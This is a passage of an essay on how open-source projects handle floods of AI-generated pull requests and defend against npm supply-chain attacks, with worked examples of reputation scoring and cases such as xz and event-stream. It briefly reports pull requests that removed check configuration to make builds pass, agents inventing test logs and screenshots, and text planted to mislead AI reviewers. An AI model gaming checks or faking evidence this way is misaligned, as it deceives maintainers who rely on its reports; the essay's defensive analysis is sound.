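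The merge rate is easy to check, and it counts failures as well as successes, so a person can't raise it simply by sending more pull requests. But it depends heavily on where someone contributes. A developer who takes on hard problems in a strict project will look worse than one who fixes typos in a lenient one. The merge rate also counts every pull request closed without merging as a failure, whatever the reason. Raskin and colleagues found 12 flagged pull requests that maintainers had closed because newer ones replaced them, in some cases reusing part of the work.

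Vouching gates make this worse. Of the 714 pull requests that Pi's gate closed, 654 were never merged, and each would lower its sender's merge rate even if its only fault was the missing approval. As more projects automatically close pull requests from unapproved people, the merge rate will become a weaker measure of code quality.

Good Egg has two older models that users can still choose. One scores people by their place in a network of contributors and projects. The other combines that network score with the merge rate and the account's age in a logistic regression, a standard way to turn several measurements into one probability:

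p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × network score + b₂ × merge rate + b₃ × account age))

The weights b₀ to b₃ come from fitting the formula to past cases. 2ndSetAI has since made the merge rate alone the default. The README does not explain why, but the change suggests that the network and the account's age added too little to be worth the complexity.

Superagent, a software vendor, weights its ingredients by hand. Superagent's *Contributor Trust* gives identity 25 percent, behavior 45 percent and the content of contributions 30 percent:

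score = 0.25 × identity + 0.45 × behavior + 0.30 × content − penalties

If each part has a maximum of 100, a contributor with 80, 60 and 50 gets 20 + 27 + 15 = 62. Superagent subtracts 12 points for concrete signs of malicious intent at its "caution" level, which would leave 50. It doesn't deduct points for careless code unless there is also evidence of deception, so a high score is a judgment about honesty, not competence. The merge rate addresses a different doubt, although either program would report its result as trust.

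### Ranking people by their links

The index that rosslazer built from public Vouch files measures whom a person is connected to. He describes its weighting by stars in words only, and as a formula it would be:

score = sum of w(stars) over all projects that vouch for the person

where w grows with the number of stars.

Suppose there are three projects. Atlas has 10,000 stars and has vouched for Gita, Hugo and Ines. Birch has 200 stars and has vouched for Hugo. Cobalt has one star and has vouched only for its owner, Jonas. If w is the number of stars, Gita and Ines score 10,000, Hugo scores 10,200 and Jonas scores 1, so Hugo's work for Birch hardly counts.

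The user chabad360 objected that this would push people toward large projects, because a small contribution there would earn a much higher score than the same work in a small project. Weighting by the logarithm of the stars would soften the effect, giving Gita 4, Hugo 6.3 and Jonas 0. But a large project's vouch would still count for more, and stars measure a project's popularity, not how carefully it vouches.

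chabad360 suggested something closer to PageRank, the method Google first used to order web pages. PageRank treats a link as an endorsement, and an endorsement counts for more if it comes from a page that is itself well endorsed. To apply it here, draw a link between each person and each project that vouched for them. In every round, people and projects divide their current score equally among their links, and each receives a new score:

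new score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (sum of the shares received)

The 0.15 is a base amount that everyone gets regardless of links.

All seven start with a score of 1. In the first round, Hugo receives a third of Atlas's point and all of Birch's, so his new score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.33 = 1.28. Gita receives only a third of Atlas's point and drops to 0.43. Atlas receives all of Gita's and Ines's points and half of Hugo's, so its new score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 2.5 = 2.28. Atlas therefore has more to pass on in the second round, and Gita rises to 0.79.

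| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 if only Atlas gets a base amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Hugo | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Ines | 1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Jonas | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Atlas | 1 | 2.28 | 1.43 | 2.01 |
| Birch | 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Cobalt | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

After many rounds the scores settle at about 0.66 for Gita and Ines, 1.23 for Hugo and 1.00 for Jonas. Hugo comes first because two projects vouched for him, which is what chabad360 wanted. But Jonas beats Gita, although nobody except Jonas has vouched for him, because Atlas splits its score among three people while Cobalt passes its whole score back to its only member. Plain PageRank has removed the advantage of working for a large project, but it now favors people who work alone.

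Personalized PageRank corrects this by giving the whole base amount, here 7 × 0.15 = 1.05, to the project for which the scores are calculated. The last column shows the scores calculated for Atlas after two rounds. Jonas has no connection to Atlas, so his score falls by 15 percent each round toward zero, while Gita's settles at 0.90 and Hugo's at 1.41. Good Egg's network models also use personalized scoring, with a default setting of 0.85, on links that come from contributions and vary in weight.

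With this correction, Jonas would still score zero even if Cobalt were a respected project with fifty contributors, none of whom had worked on Atlas or Birch. A personalized score measures how close someone is to the people a project already knows, so an experienced developer from another field can score as low as a spammer.

rosslazer replied that he liked the idea of PageRank but had chosen the most basic method because so few projects used Vouch. That is reasonable, since with few vouches most people have no links to rank by. The shortage of vouches is also a reason against his plan to let the index approve contributors automatically.

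### Do the scores predict anything?

A proper test would take past pull requests, compute each sender's score using only what was public beforehand, and compare the scores with whether the requests were merged. Researchers often summarize such a test with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen merged pull request came from a higher-scoring sender than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

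There is much less published support for these scores. Good Egg's README mentions validation data but reports only one result, that accounts less than a year old tend to have lower merge rates, and gives no figure for it. rosslazer announced his index without any test. The case for scoring therefore rests mostly on how plausible the signals are.

Even a high AUC would not by itself show that contributors with good records write better code. Maintainers took a contributor's reputation into account before coding agents existed, and if they favor people with good records, those records will predict merges regardless of code quality. To separate reputation from code quality, researchers would need maintainers to judge changes without seeing who sent them.

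### People without a record

Hugging Face's objection applies to all of these methods. Farid has no merged pull requests, no vouches and a new account. An introduction could get him vouched for, but none of the scores take introductions into account.

The usual reply is that a score should only sort the queue and never close anything. Good Egg follows this principle by recommending manual review for changes from people with low trust, and it distinguishes "unknown" from "low". Superagent doesn't treat missing GitHub data as evidence against anyone. A newcomer then moves down the queue but can still contribute.

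That reply works only if maintainers get to the end of the queue, and at Lamb's project even regular contributors wait weeks. In a project that busy, a pull request at the bottom may go unreviewed for as long as one that a gate has closed, and its sender won't even get a message explaining what to do next.

Sorting contributors by score also helps less when many of them have no record. Hugging Face says that first-time contributors and others who send low-effort changes made with agents now account for most of what Transformers receives. The number of pull requests it classified as AI-written rose from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026. A first-time contributor's score is "unknown" whether the change is careful or careless, so the maintainer has to read the change to find out. Scores should help more in projects like the ones Afroz and colleagues studied,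 where most of the extra pull requests came from people with a record.

A project can also combine scoring with vouching. It could let people with several merged changes through automatically and ask only the others to introduce themselves, so that its members vouch for far fewer people. GitHub's cap already allows something similar, with automatic exemptions for people who have a record and a list that maintainers keep by hand for people they know some other way.

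## The case for judging the change, not its sender

Neither a list of vouches nor a score measures the quality of Farid's bug fix. A third group of maintainers would ignore who Farid is and judge the fix. They argue that a good change from a stranger is still good. Pi's maintainers, for example, merged 60 good pull requests that their gate had closed.

This approach also treats everyone alike. Someone with a stolen account or a carefully built profile faces the same tests as Farid, and so does a trusted regular who sends a bad patch. The tests still have to be good enough to catch malicious code that looks harmless.

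*To Ban or not to Ban*, by researchers at Peking University, sorts 67 well-known projects by how they handle AI-written contributions. Thirteen mainly apply their ordinary standards, whatever tool the contributor used. The maintainers of one of these, the data transfer program curl, hold contributors to the same quality and licensing rules "independent if AI is used or not".

### Why maintainers reject pull requests

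Raskin and colleagues read the discussions on 1,779 of the slop pull requests they collected and coded the reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing them. The table regroups these codes by what someone has to look at to give each reason. A pull request can have several codes, so the totals count reasons rather than pull requests.

| What the reason rests on | Reasons maintainers gave | Total |
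|---|---|---|
| Test results, the description or the list of issues | Ignores the contribution guidelines 88, duplicate 76, too little evidence of testing 67, build failure 42, issue already fixed 18, issue assigned to someone else 15 | 306 |
| The content of the change | Makes no sense 122, pointless 92, incorrect fix 64, inconsistent 49, speculative 46, too large or too small 37, poor quality 36, replaced by a newer pull request 12, trivial 5, possibly malicious 3 | 466 |
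| The use of AI | Breaks the project's AI policy 141, objection on principle 9, signature left by an AI tool 7 | 157 |
| The sender | Profile 82, stopped responding 20, own purposes such as advertising 13 | 115 |
| No stated ground | No reason given 439, "looks AI to me" 117 | 556 |

Maintainers gave 1,161 reasons for rejecting changes and gave no reason in 439 other cases. About two thirds of the reasons concern the change, and one in ten concerns the sender. Most of the stated reasons would therefore apply whoever had sent the change.

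Maintainers may not always give their real reason for closing a contribution. Raskin and colleagues warn that people tend to give respectable reasons when they explain a decision afterward, so a maintainer who distrusts an unfamiliar account may simply call the change pointless. Closures without an explanation are also the largest group. The researchers suspect fatigue, although some projects may have a policy of not answering such senders. A comment like "Looks AI to me" is hardly more useful to the contributor, who can't fix or dispute it.

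Software can help find the 306 problems in the first row. The 466 in the second usually need a reader who knows the project.

### Six filters in order

Projects that judge the work try to start with the tests that take the least effort, so that people read only the changes that pass. A pull request can go through up to six tests.

The first applies before there is any code to read. The contributor describes a problem in an issue, and a maintainer agrees it is worth solving. PyTorch, a machine learning library, requires every pull request to have an issue that is ready for someone to work on. This stops unwanted work early, such as the thousand-line pull requests for unrequested features that the maintainers of Docusaurus, a website builder, complain about.

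A link to an issue proves little by itself, since 66.6 percent of the slop pull requests already had one. An agent can pick an issue from a public list or open one itself. In an email that Afroz and colleagues read, a mentor described someone who opened a nonsensical AI-written issue and then sent an AI-written "fix" that deleted large blocks of code. A maintainer therefore has to approve each issue, which shifts the work of reading from pull requests to issues.

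Issues are shorter than patches but can be harder to check. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) studied the AI rules of 209 projects and found seven, including the scientific Python libraries NumPy and Matplotlib, that allow AI-written code if the contributor discloses it but forbid AI-written issue descriptions. Tests can catch broken code, but someone has to try to reproduce a bug to find out that it was invented. According to Afroz and colleagues, curl ended its six-year security bug bounty program in January 2026, after the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty.

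Automated checks, including scans for known problems, come next and take none of a maintainer's time. But tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, described AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". Only 42 of the reasons in the Namur study were build failures, so most slop that reached a maintainer either built correctly or had a more obvious fault. Some changes tamper with the checks themselves. Raskin and colleagues found a pull request to Uptime Kuma, a monitoring tool, that removed the configuration for the checks to make the build pass. A project can prevent this by requiring a maintainer to approve any edit to the configuration.

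Some projects also want proof that the contributor ran the change. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires a pasted extract from the contributor's own test logs with every functional change. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that closes pull requests without such proof. These rules catch people who never tried their code, unless they fake the proof. An agent can invent a log, and mentors have reported AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist. Proof is more reliable if the project can rerun the test itself.

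Asking the author to explain a change tests whether anyone understands it. Robles and German classify 34 of the projects they studied as regulating AI without banning it, and all 34 require contributors to understand what they submit. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking why the change is needed, how it works and which alternatives failed. They argue that an agent can fake a patch more easily than it can fake understanding through several rounds of review. That advantage may not last. Afroz and colleagues ask how quickly agents will learn to pass such tests, and Lamb already suspects that AI writes some of the replies he gets.

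Asking for an explanation also means judging the sender along with the patch. It may work against people who write English poorly and use AI to express themselves. Robles and German propose that AI rules not exclude contributors who could not take part without AI help.

An AI reviewer can then read the whole change before any maintainer does, and may notice a bug or a description that doesn't match the code. CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, flagged one pull request in the Namur study for "several hallmarks of a low-value contribution". An AI reviewer is less able to judge whether the change fits the project's plans, which may not be written down. A stranger could also include text in the change that misleads the reviewer, so its approval should not be enough to merge anything. Some bots try to detect AI authorship instead of faults, which doesn't judge the change on its merits. In the Namur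 study, bots rejected 54 pull requests only because they looked AI-generated.

### What human reviewers look for

A person makes the final decision, which seems to be harder when the code is AI-written. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Almost 65 percent said they initially trusted the AI ones less. For AI-written changes, 55.2 percent counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written ones, while fewer accepted test coverage as sufficient for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. The share who would block approval while doubts remained was 43.9 percent for AI-written changes and 19.4 percent for human-written ones.

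These are reports of what reviewers think they do. Singh and colleagues measured behavior in an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite. They had 385 developers decide whether to accept a proposed revision, and varied whether the label named a human or an AI as the writer. The label had no statistically supported effect, which is encouraging for the idea that reviewers can judge code on its merits. But developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, so careful reading, the last check, is weakest on large and complicated changes.

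The same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), also gives evidence against the profile checks described earlier. It found that reviewers did not reject a change simply because AI had written it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, validation beyond the automated checks, and someone who would maintain the code after it was merged. With newcomers, they cared more about how the person took part in the current review than about a profile alone.

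The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change lacks these things. A contributor can supply most of them without prior standing in the project. Responsibility after the merge is different because it is a promise about the future, which nobody can verify by reading the change.

### What practitioners say they would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers, drew up 11 ways of coping with AI-generated contributions, and asked 229 open source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. Tightening automated checks ranked first, with 73 percent likely or very likely to do it. Another 71 percent were likely to close changes with obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites or missing approval, and 67 percent were likely to ask contributors to show that they understand their work. Fewer were likely to use an AI reviewer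 as a first filter (48 percent) or to base trust on verified identity or endorsement by trusted members (39 percent).

The survey appears to clearly favor judging the change, but it measured willingness to use these methods and did not test whether any of them reduces slop or saves time. The ranking also closely follows effort, which the researchers rated by how much work the interviewed maintainers said each method took. All four high-effort methods, including endorsement, got less than 50 percent, while every low- or medium-effort method got at least 58 percent.

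Fifty-eight percent of respondents would also flag submissions by signals about the sender, such as account age and bursts of pull requests. The endorsement question combined two ideas, proving that a contributor is a real person and having a member vouch for them. The kind of introduction Hashimoto asks for is closer to another method on the list, making contributors explain their plans or get permission before review, which 62 percent liked. The 39 percent is therefore a poor measure of support for vouching.

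Afroz and colleagues worry about the popular solutions. Strict automatic closing of contributions takes little effort and gives maintainers immediate relief, but it does the most harm to the rough first attempts through which projects have always gained new members. The damage may take years to appear, because contributors need that long to become maintainers.

### Rules about AI itself

Some projects reject AI-written code regardless of its quality. *To Ban or not to Ban* counts 14 such projects among its 67, while another 40 accept AI use under conditions such as disclosure and human responsibility. Robles and German found 42 bans among their 209 projects. Both samples include only projects that already have rules about AI, so they don't represent open source as a whole. In an earlier count that Robles and German build on, only 118 of 1,000 popular projects had AI policies.

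Projects with bans most often mention the burden on maintainers (34 of 42), code quality (33) and uncertainty over copyright (24). Robles and German judge the main reason to be quality for 18 projects, copyright for 16 and ethical objections for 8. Better models weaken the quality argument, which may persuade fewer projects in a few years, but they don't resolve the copyright concerns. The maintainers of QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, decline AI-generated code because they consider its legal status unsettled, and reviewers can't settle that by reading the code.

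A ban is also hard to enforce because it depends on how the contributor produced the change. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9 percent of the slop pull requests in the Namur study, and in another 1.6 percent after a maintainer asked. Otherwise the maintainer has to guess, and a careful contributor who uses AI without disclosing it will usually get through.

One argument for banning AI-generated code is that a change's value depends partly on who sends it. The maintainers of Zig, a programming language, see reviewing a newcomer's first pull request as a way to help someone who may become a trusted contributor. If an agent wrote the code, the review teaches the newcomer little. Godot (2026), a game engine project, gave a similar reason for tightening its rules, saying that reviewers find it hard to justify spending their free time on feedback that goes to a machine.

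If this argument is right, a clumsy patch from a student who is learning may be worth more to a project than a correct one from a student's agent. A project that judges only the patch would then choose the wrong one. The argument matters most to volunteer projects that need new maintainers, and less to companies that pay theirs.

### Projects closed to outside code

A few projects now refuse outside pull requests altogether. tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would close them automatically. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) explained that the project already accepts AI-written code and that he writes code with AI himself, so he thought the debate about detecting AI missed the point. He conceded that some of the AI pull requests were correct, but according to Open Source Ready's *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests*, he complained that most came with misleading context and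 little follow-up from contributors. tldraw is an imperfect example because its license is not open source, as Willison (2026) notes. But Shigeoka (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*, reports that Ladybird, an independent browser engine, stopped taking public pull requests on June 5.

According to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026), the maintainers of Flue, a framework for building agents, close every pull request from outsiders but still want the ideas in it. They turn it into an issue if it reports or fixes a bug, or a discussion if it asks for a feature, and then use their own agents to write the code. Under this system, Farid's bug would get attention, but his fix would serve only as a suggestion.

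The most complete figures come from AI SDK, a toolkit for adding AI to applications, made by the web hosting company Vercel and downloaded from npm more than 20 million times a week. By late June 2026 it had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the agents Vercel built in response. AI SDK still takes outside pull requests, but the agents sort them and write many of the fixes themselves.

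In July, for example, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites from a web search. One agent classified the request as a feature. Another confirmed that the option did not exist by writing a small program that failed without it, then wrote a specification. A third wrote the code and tested it by running a real search with Wikipedia blocked, and a fourth reviewed the result for risks. Grammel read the evidence and the code before merging it. Because the project had run the tests itself, he did not have to trust a stranger's log.

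After about four weeks, these agents were writing 25 to 35 percent of the pull requests merged each week. They also closed over 75 percent of all issues closed in July. By early August, open issues had fallen 17 percent, from 1,022 to 844. Vercel sells the services the system runs on, and the post gives no figure for how often the agents' changes later needed repair. A person still merges everything, so the agents reduce the effort of reviewing each change but do not remove the need for review.

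Refusing outside code also abandons the principle of ignoring the sender. MacManus quotes Grammel as saying that his team comes to trust a particular agent setup after it has succeeded many times with one kind of bug, and that projects should consider "not necessarily trusting the community". The team is relying on a track record, but for its own agents instead of for people. That may be sound, since the team controls the instructions and sees every failure, but a stranger's good change can no longer be accepted on its merits.

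### Whether reading comes too late

Defenders of vouching reply that judging the change takes reviewers' time, which is scarce. Even some maintainers who don't care whether AI wrote the code agree that it is. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, told contributors that "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation."

The Namur study supports this reply. Software could have helped with about a quarter of the stated reasons (306 of 1,161). For most of the others, somebody had to open the pull request and judge it. A project can look up Farid's name without anyone reading his pull request, but it may lose his fix.

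When a project keeps a list of vouched contributors, their work still needs tests, evidence and review.

The two approaches are similar for newcomers because the maintainer reads a few sentences instead of a patch, whether approving an issue or accepting an introduction. Pi's original gate did both at once. But an approved issue covers one task, whoever does it, so Farid needs no standing in the project, though he has to ask again for the next task. A vouch also lets in later work that nobody has agreed to, so approving tasks gives a project better control over what newcomers work on.

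## The case for guarding releases: how trusted package accounts failed

Vouches, scores and careful review all control what an outsider can get into a project's code. People who worry mainly about supply-chain attacks reply that the worst ones have bypassed these controls. The attackers either earned permission to change the code or publish the package, or stole an account that already had it. Checks on newcomers do not apply to accounts with that permission.

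A bad release also does far more harm than a bad pull request. Installing one library usually installs dozens of others that it depends on, and tools often install new versions automatically, so a malicious version of a popular package can reach thousands of companies within an hour.

### Two newcomers who earned their access

event-stream was a small JavaScript library on npm that many other packages depended on. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, had mostly stopped working on it. According to Snyk, a security company, a user called right9ctrl offered to help maintain it, and Tarr granted publishing rights. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in an industry group's catalog of attacks, adds that right9ctrl had already made a series of meaningful contributions.

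npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* dates the attack to September 9, 2018, when right9ctrl released a version that depended on a new package, flatmap-stream. The new package's files looked innocent on GitHub, but the copy on npm contained hidden code. It did nothing on most machines. Its target was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and it stole keys from Copay users who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm's security team learned of it on November 26, after a developer had looked into why another tool was printing an odd warning.

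A vouch would not have stopped this. Any project would vouch for someone who had sent several useful changes, and Tarr gave right9ctrl much more than permission to open pull requests.

The attack on xz, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, took longer to prepare. Lasse Collin maintained xz largely alone. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably false identities, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and began making releases. Two of these, in early 2024, contained a backdoor in a library that the remote login program on some Linux systems loads indirectly.

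Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that remote logins on his test systems were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that most of the backdoor was disguised as test data in the project's repository, and one part existed only in the release files. He thought the committer, who had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes on mailing lists, was more likely malicious than the victim of a stolen account. Few Linux distributions had yet adopted the two affected versions, and most of those only in pre-release editions. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund's post, noted that the attacker clearly had the key used to sign releases, so even a valid signature gave no protection.

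Collin would surely have vouched for Jia Tan after the first few patches. Shared lists could have made things worse, because Collin's vouch would have admitted Jia Tan to every project that used xz's list. A reputation score would have failed too, since patient, useful work also raises a score.

### A stolen login

Josh Junon, known on npm as Qix, maintained chalk and debug, two small, widely used JavaScript libraries. In September 2025 he received a fake npm email telling him to update his two-factor login. According to The Hacker News (2025), the linked page captured his username, password and one-time code, and the attacker used them to publish malicious versions of 20 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week.

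fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* reproduces the public exchange that followed. About an hour after the first bad release, Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, warned Junon that his account seemed to have been taken over. Junon confirmed it, apologized and said he had had a stressful week. The malicious code redirected cryptocurrency payments that people made in their browsers. npm and Junon had the bad versions removed the same day, and CNCF TAG Security's *npm phishing campaign* puts the loss at only about $500 by September 9.

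Junon deserved his reputation, and every project that knew him would have vouched for him. Whoever stole his account would also have gained those vouches, and denouncing Junon afterward would have punished the victim of the theft.

### Worms that spread through maintainers

Within a week of that attack, someone had automated the theft of accounts with Shai-Hulud, a worm, or program that spreads by copying itself. It ran when someone installed an infected package, and it searched the machine for passwords and access tokens, which let a program act on a person's behalf. If it found any that could publish to npm, it released infected versions of the victim's own packages. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the worm on September 14, 2025, and removed more than 500 packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. A second wave in November infected almost 500 packages and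 exposed over 26,000 repositories in less than a day, CyberScoop reported.

The worm published through maintainers' own accounts and sent no pull requests, so a vouching gate would never have run.

One later attack did begin with a stranger's pull request. In May 2026, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), an attacker opened a harmless-looking pull request to TanStack, which makes widely used libraries for building websites. One of the project's workflows processed it with too much permission, a danger that anyone writing a gate must also avoid. This let the attacker tamper with stored files that the release process later reused. The next day the project's own release system published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Nobody had stolen an npm token. TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders,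 who noticed it within about 20 minutes.

Vouch might not have prevented this either. Its check starts when someone opens a pull request, at the same time as the project's other workflows, so the dangerous workflow could have finished before Vouch closed the pull request. A list of trusted people would have helped more if it had controlled who could start workflows. GitHub added settings for that in June 2026, along with safer defaults for the kind of workflow involved. Even then, the attacker could have asked for a vouch first.

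A week later, on May 19, attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.

The ChainDrop worm followed on August 4. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, traces it to the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a storage library with more than 150 million weekly downloads. Whoever controlled the account put the malware directly into the project's main copy and started its normal release process. The worm then used credentials stolen from each new victim to spread, reaching 444 packages in under four hours. It also left files in keyv's repository that would run the malware when a developer opened the project in a common code editor or with a coding agent. The affected packages had a combined two billion monthly installs, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ChainDrop Worm Hits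 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*.

Vouch would have had no pull request to check. Trent (2026) judges in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks went from novel to ordinary during 2026.

### Logins, build systems and records

Each defense against these attacks establishes a narrow fact rather than relying on anyone's opinion of the maintainer, and it fails when an attacker can make that fact true.

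A stronger login shows that the person signing in has a particular device. The one-time code Junon typed was a second factor, but people can be tricked into typing a code on the wrong website. A security key checks the website's address and won't respond to an imitation, so it would probably have stopped this attack. GitHub's plan for npm replaces one-time codes with such keys. GitHub says that since June 2026 npm has also blocked changes from high-impact accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react.

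Stronger logins don't help if the attacker never has to log in. In March 2026 someone published a malicious version of axios, a popular library for web requests. Adventures in Nodeland reports that the attacker took over a session in which the maintainer was already logged in. Likhith attributes the release to a stolen npm token, which would also have let the attacker publish without logging in.

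Trusted publishing removes the stored tokens that worms look for. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may release a package. When that workflow runs, the build service proves its identity to the registry and gets short-lived permission to publish. PyPI introduced this in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. Trusted publishing shows that a release came from the project's own build system, but TanStack and keyv both used it, and their attackers published through those build systems.

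With build records, usually called provenance, the build service signs a statement of which repository, code version and workflow produced a package, and anyone can check it later. Such records would have made the event-stream and xz attacks harder to hide. Both relied on release files that differed from the public source, and with a record the attackers would have had to put all of their code where other people could read it.

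But people have to look at the changes. The attacker made the malicious change to keyv in public about half an hour before the release, and the first public alarm came 43 minutes after the release. The provenance record for that release was genuine. Likhith writes that provenance proves which version of the code the system built, but not that anyone authorized it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts the TanStack wave as the first to produce malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

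Many users don't check signatures or records. Robertson (2026) found in *Release signing can make a second WordPress update server safe to use* that WordPress's updater has skipped its signature check by default since June 2024, and that the only key on its list expired in 2021. PyPI removed support for PGP signatures in 2023, partly because hardly anyone used them. In OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026), the maintainers of Sylva, a cloud software project, say they cannot easily verify the packages they depend on because most have neither signatures nor build records.

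### Waiting before installing

With a waiting period, or cooldown, the user's tools reject any version that is less than, say, seven days old. This requires no knowledge of the author or the build. Passing the check means only that the version has been public for a week without anyone raising an alarm that led to its removal, so the protection depends on how soon people notice an attack.

| Attack | Time from bad release to warning | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
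|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | 78 days | no |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | no |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | about 1 hour | yes |
| TanStack, 2026 | about 20 minutes | yes |
| keyv (ChainDrop), 2026 | 43 minutes | yes |

Waiting works well against account thieves, who have to act before the owner gets the account back and tend to attack many packages at once, but it works badly against someone who has earned access and can be patient and selective.

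In the recent cases, the alarm came mostly from researchers and companies that examine new releases as soon as they appear, and they would continue to do so even if everyone else waited to install them. GitHub also scans every new npm version. More than 30,000 packages arrive each day and hundreds contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection, because even a 1 percent rate of false alarms would hold up hundreds of legitimate releases. Scanning alone is not reliable enough. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September a worm payload that researchers had already documented got into four npm releases. The event-stream and xz attacks each came to light because an ordinary developer noticed something odd on a real machine, and that kind of discovery would come later if everyone waited.

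Waiting also delays ordinary updates. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, reports that his company's seven-day rule blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and that the ones he looked at were normal releases. Delaying a security fix would be more serious, so Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's dependencies, proposes security updates immediately, while since July it has waited three days by default before proposing others. Companies can also set GitHub's new package firewall to block brand-new versions (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*).

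Another change slows worms by preventing packages from running installation scripts without the user's approval. It came in version 12 of the npm program, released on July 8 (Trent, 2026, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). ChainDrop still spread through an installation script four weeks later, presumably because many machines had older versions.

### A second approval

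In May 2026 npm made staged publishing available to everyone. A project's build system can upload a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) calls this "proof of presence". Staged publishing would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, because the maintainers would have found 84 versions awaiting approval that they had not meant to release. It would probably have stopped the keyv release too, if the attacker had access to the GitHub account but not the npm one.

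A maintainer's approval gives less assurance when an attacker hides malware in a release that the maintainer is expecting. The maintainer can inspect the package first, but it is tempting to approve it unread.

Staged publishing is also optional. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026) quotes one developer who wanted everyone to turn it on that day and another who said it helps only "if maintainers actually use it". npm is pushing maintainers toward it by planning to end direct publishing in January 2027 for tokens that bypass the second factor, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). Projects that can't move to trusted publishing can use tokens that only submit versions for approval.

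One person can still submit and approve the same version, so Jia Tan would have passed this step easily. Requiring two people to agree is stricter. Sylva, for example, requires at least two approvals before merging major changes. A similar rule for every change to keyv's main copy might have stopped ChainDrop, if Wray's account alone could not have switched it off.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the second person matters. Suppose a project has five maintainers, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If any one of them can publish, the chance that an attacker can too is

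1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

If two must agree, the attacker needs at least two of the five accounts, and the chance is

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.1 percent

This is about fifty times lower. Without the rule, each additional maintainer raises the risk. The calculation assumes that accounts are compromised independently, which is too optimistic because a worm can spread from one maintainer's machine to another's and one phishing email can go to the whole team.

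The rule is hardest to apply in the projects that most need it. Tarr and Collin each worked mostly alone, and in both cases the second person to join the project was the attacker.

### Vouching for code instead of people

Two approvals don't guarantee that anyone has read the code, especially the code in a project's dependencies. Two tools for the programming language Rust address this by recording who has reviewed which version of a package, so their users vouch for code rather than for people, as they would in Vouch.

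Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released cargo-vet in 2022. A project that uses it keeps a file of audits. Each audit names a package, a version, a reviewer and a standard. "safe-to-run" means that developers can run the package on their own machines without unpleasant surprises, and "safe-to-deploy" means that it won't introduce a serious security flaw into software that the project ships. Because reading a whole package again for each update would take too long, an audit can also cover only the changes between two versions:

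```
[[audits.parser]]
who = "Dana"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
delta = "1.4.0 -> 1.5.0"
```

For every dependency, cargo-vet looks for an unbroken chain of audits. If one reviewer has read all of version 1.4.0 and another has read the changes up to 1.5.0, the project can use 1.5.0. If a thief then steals the package author's account and publishes 1.5.1, the check fails, however respected the author is, because no audit covers that version. Reviewers compare the packages as users download them, so they can also see code hidden only in the release files.

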